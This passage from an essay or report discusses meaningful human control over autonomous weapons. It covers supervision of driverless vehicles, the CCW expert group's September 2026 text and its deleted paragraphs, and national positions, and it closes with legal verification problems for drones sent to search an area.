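Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's main point that a person can control something without being close to it in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. Ordering her to consider all this does not give her the knowledge to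 do it. Relying on a computer may also weaken her sense that its decisions are hers.

This only partly answers Asaro and O'Connell. The officer who approves each attack may know no more about the software than the general does, as the Patriot crews discovered. But she has more recent information, and can see, for example, that a bus has stopped on a road that was empty an hour ago. Limits set in advance can replace her approval where such changes are unlikely, as at sea or over trenches that civilians left long before.

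### Where stopping is the safe response

Remote supervision works better for trains and cars because the machine can usually stop and wait for help. What each machine does when it loses contact shows the difference:

| Machine | Usual response to a lost link | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless train | Stops, or continues to the next station | Passengers who may be stuck for a while |
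| Driverless taxi | Keeps driving by itself, or stops if it needs help | Road users behind it, including ambulances |
| Reaper drone | Follows a preset route until contact returns | People below, if it crashes |
| Attack drone with last-mile autonomy | Continues to the target the pilot marked | Anyone who has since come near the target |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that designers can also improve control by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control in a lane without any. Driverless railways already do this by fencing off the track.

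Supervisors still need to know when to stop a train. The dispatchers in Yokohama had no alarm, and the control-room staff in Taichung could not work out in time what their alarms meant. In both cases the safe response was simple, but the supervisors did not know it was needed.

Driverless taxis need more help because streets are less predictable. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo said its taxis were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Stopping protected the passengers but could have delayed a fire engine.

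A remote assistant can also give the wrong answer. According to a preliminary NTSB report, a Waymo taxi in Austin requested help in January 2026 when it came to a school bus. The assistant wrongly indicated that the bus was not displaying its stop signals, and the taxi drove past. The request was appropriate, but the taxi would have been safer staying where it was until the bus moved off.

A dispatcher who stops a train by mistake only causes a delay, but the safe response for a weapon depends on whose safety is at stake. Holding fire usually protects civilians near the target. An attack drone that breaks off over an empty field could be crashed there, but over a city it would still have to come down somewhere with its explosives on board. If a warship's crew switch off their gun because they are unsure about an approaching object, they may save an airliner, or they may be killed seconds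 later.

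## What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed how much control people should keep over weapons that select their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a text that describes autonomous weapons and sets out rules for using them. In November the convention's 128 member states gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

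### How the consensus rule works

The members decide by consensus, so any single country can block a proposal, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains. If 127 states wanted to ban drones that hunt people and one refused, there would be no ban. The majority could only look for wording that the last state would accept, which usually means a vaguer or optional rule.

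The experts' mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) meeting report, also required consensus. They had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so they could agree on its contents without deciding whether it would be a treaty, a political declaration or a handbook.

The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, and members have sometimes reached agreement under it. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. A year later they could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so the states that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face a similar choice between a weak text that includes these countries and a stronger one that probably would not.

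Support for negotiations extends beyond the convention to the UN General Assembly. In 2025, 156 states supported an Assembly resolution asking the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in October 2026. The Assembly can pass such resolutions by majority vote, but they are not binding.

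### From the December draft to the September text

The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the draft text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of December 18, 2025, opens by noting that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three later versions, from June, July and September 2026, before the final report. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. That may be why The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the Saturday.

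Hours before the experts adopted the text, the chair recorded how they understood the definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A week later he summarised the whole text for the member states, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His statements show several changes since December but do not give the final wording of every rule.

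| Subject | Draft of December 18, 2025 | Text adopted on September 4, 2026, as the chair described it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | A system that "is capable of" this, whatever its purpose or main function |
| Targets set by people | A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets | A weapon still counts if people choose only a class of targets |
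| Limits on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Measures for exercising control, which his summary does not list |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities and effects | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
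| Responsibility | Remains with states and people, and "cannot be transferred to machines" | Measures on responsibility and accountability |

Under the definition the experts adopted, a drone is an autonomous weapon if it can attack by itself. They rejected proposals to define autonomous weapons by their purpose or main function, because a manufacturer could then have called such a drone a reconnaissance aircraft and treated its ability to attack as an extra.

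The chair also explained when a human's choice of target places a weapon outside the definition. Suppose an officer sees a column of six tanks and sends a drone to attack any of them. She has identified a specific group of targets, and for that reason the drone does not count as autonomous. If she orders it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, she has chosen only a class of target, and the drone counts as autonomous because its software determines which tank to attack.

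The December draft set more specific limits, saying that states should restrict the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time or fit a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning during the mission. Some version of this last rule seems to have lasted until the final hours, because Türkiye then recorded its understanding of a paragraph about missions that a person has authorised in advance.

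The December draft ruled out the excuse that the drone made the decision. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The principle was hardly controversial, since the convention's members had endorsed much the same sentence in 2019, but it leaves open which officer, engineer or official should answer for a death. The draft also required states to have effective ways to investigate possible violations and act on them, which matters more to a victim's family if the army would otherwise investigate itself in private.

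### The paragraphs that disappeared

A week after the agreement, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of far-reaching changes that a few delegations had brought in at the last minute. The delegate did not list them in that speech, but one of the deleted paragraphs was the former paragraph 34. On September 3 the chair told delegates that he had removed it, and Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of its rule on manufacturing, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

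The corresponding rule in the December draft says that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Since the delegations could not agree on either word, he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

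The deletion matters because the law of war mostly regulates how armies use weapons. A state that uses an indiscriminate drone breaks the law with or without the deleted paragraph, but the paragraph would also have covered the factory that builds the drone and the government that exports it, before anyone launches it.

The December draft also asked states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects", but this limit was gone by July. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked the experts to restore a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Many other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or intended purpose, so they are far more likely than a tank to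 change status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use.

### Whether to ban weapons that target people

The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that use a target profile representing people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that armed groups and criminals might acquire them, and that police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

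Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition would also prohibit any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control, and would restrict the rest.

Opponents of a ban can answer that the danger depends on where an army uses the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is right as far as distinction goes, because a drone that attacks soldiers in trenches that civilians left months ago might never encounter a civilian.

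But the Red Cross's argument also covers soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The same trench may hold such soldiers, and nobody has shown that software can recognise them reliably. A ban would also spare officers from judging in each place whether the software is good enough. However, inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because a software update could enable a drone built to find trucks to find people.

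The Red Cross's two proposals would protect different victims. A ban on targeting people would probably not have applied to the drone in Zaporizhzhia if it was aiming at propane tanks. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have ruled out that attack, because a petrol station becomes a military objective only through how people use it, if at all.

The experts seem to have adopted neither proposal. The chair mentioned no such rule in his summary, and after the November conference the Red Cross was still calling on states to prohibit weapons that directly target people.

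### Whether existing law is enough

The states that want a treaty argue that the current rules are too open to interpretation. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. The delegate also said that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the issues the experts had left open. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

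Russia told the same meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but thought each state should decide what form that control takes.

The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules in November. In the experts' earlier meetings, it had argued that the law of war already provides the framework and that states should work out how to apply it to particular uses. American officials have argued that a ban might do harm because more accurate weapons could spare civilians.

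Russia and the United States are right that no new treaty is needed to make it illegal to attack a civilian petrol station. States disagree about what a commander must do if she never sees the target. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, but it does not specify how to do this when software selects the target after launch. If each state chooses its own form of control, Russia could say that a person exercised control over the Zaporizhzhia drone by sending it to that petrol station. A treaty could rule out this interpretation, but only for states that joined it.

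Türkiye accepted the experts' text but interpreted it narrowly. Its delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Under this interpretation, a weapon could still act by itself within limits a person had authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself. Türkiye also opposes using the text as a basis for a binding instrument.

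A requirement for constant control would be hard to defend. Under it, a ship's crew could not let the Phalanx gun fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a jammed drone could not finish an attack on a target its pilot had marked. But if Türkiye's formula does not require constant control, it could also cover a drone that an officer authorised an hour ago to attack whatever it found. The formula does not specify how detailed the authorisation must be or how soon it expires.

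### The American rule of appropriate human judgment

US Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the setting and the function that the weapon performs. People can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the rule does not require them to steer it or approve each attack.

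A commander could therefore comply by choosing a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping and releasing a drone there to look for warships. If she released it over a town, the officials applying the directive might demand that a person approve each attack, but the phrase itself does not require it.

The directive's procedures are more demanding. The military must test a weapon under realistic conditions and give it controls that trained operators can easily understand (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded, unless it is exempt, as some supervised defensive weapons are. These requirements might have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, who trusted their computers too much. But they apply only to the US military, and the Pentagon can waive the senior review in an emergency or rewrite the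 whole policy.

A memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered an update of the directive, so the 2023 wording may not remain in force. Suppliers can also set their own terms. Anthropic, for example, refused to allow its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons.

### What the November conference decided

The experts recommended that the member states endorse their text and decide by consensus how to continue. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

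Russian objections about procedure forced the conference to cancel several meetings. Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will then recommend its legal form. This could be a binding protocol, but the states have not promised to accept one.

The decision still goes further than the previous mandate, which until 2026 allowed the experts only to formulate elements that an instrument might contain. They are now to develop the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

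The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once, and Human Rights Watch accused it of putting off the decision. Their disappointment is reasonable, because under the consensus rule a single state will still be able to block a binding protocol in 2028. The extra two years may produce clearer rules, but they give states that oppose a protocol no particular reason to accept legal obligations.

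### A drone launched at an area

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for fuel tanks that supply the enemy's army, without designating a particular tank. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the chair's reading of the adopted text, because its software chooses among objects of a certain class.

The text does not prohibit the drone for that reason alone. Its rules distinguish between uses that break the law of war and uses that people can keep within it. The officer may not launch the drone at civilian objects or use an inherently indiscriminate weapon. The July draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If that rule survived in full, it would forbid launching the drone over a city with no idea which tanks it might find. Existing law already forbids such a launch because it prohibits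 indiscriminate attacks.

A launch over open sea against enemy warships could be lawful if the software reliably distinguishes them from other ships and the officer has checked the area. Nothing in the chair's account of the text suggests that the officer would have to approve each attack.

The hard cases concern verification. In Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari divides it into four tasks:

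1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable the information is;
3. deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target;
4. confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the attacker has assessed.

Before launch, the officer can decide that enemy fuel tanks are lawful targets, but she cannot confirm that the fuel tank the drone later finds is one of them. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of enemy air defences and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand which kinds of radar are lawful targets, but the drone identifies the specific radar to attack.

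According to Sari, the Red Cross holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it operates. Suppose the officer's ten square kilometres contain 19 army fuel tanks and one belonging to a neighbourhood garage, and the software cannot tell them apart. She would not be allowed to launch, even though the drone would probably choose an army tank. If she can exclude the garage by reducing the search area, the attack may be lawful.

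Sari objects that nobody can complete the verification before launch, because the drone has not yet selected a target. If people had to make every legal determination themselves, he argues, nobody could lawfully use an autonomous weapon, a conclusion the Red Cross does not draw. He thinks software may perform some of the checks if the operator can predict how it will perform them and explain afterwards what it did.

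Sari's objection is weaker where every possible target is lawful. If the area contains 19 army tanks and nothing else the drone could mistake for one, the officer doesn't need to know which tank it will choose. She does need to know that no civilian tanker will arrive, which is why limits on area and time matter. The objection is stronger in a city, because a target's status can change between launch and impact and has to be checked throughout.

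He considers three designs for those cases. The drone could ask a person to decide, which takes time and requires a working link. It could make the legal judgments itself, but most experts doubt that current systems can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a situation it cannot assess, such as civilians or a civilian building nearby. The third design is the most realistic for a cheap drone, though the drone would often come back or crash without attacking, and the design would fail if the drone did not detect the civilians.

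The chair's account of the text does not specify which of these designs an army must use or how large an area an officer may choose. The day before adoption, the chair's draft still contained a requirement about predictability and explanation, and he acknowledged that delegations disagreed about what its terms meant. Armies will therefore have to interpret much of the text themselves.

Even the definition becomes uncertain if the officer narrows the area to one petrol station. She could identify its four propane tanks and order an attack on any of them, which would be choosing a specific group of targets, or she could order an attack on any fuel tank at that address, which would be choosing a class. The drone, software and flight could be identical in both cases, so an investigator with only the wreckage might be unable to tell which order she gave. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests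 that the drone should count as autonomous in both cases, while his explanation of specific groups suggests that it should count only in the second.
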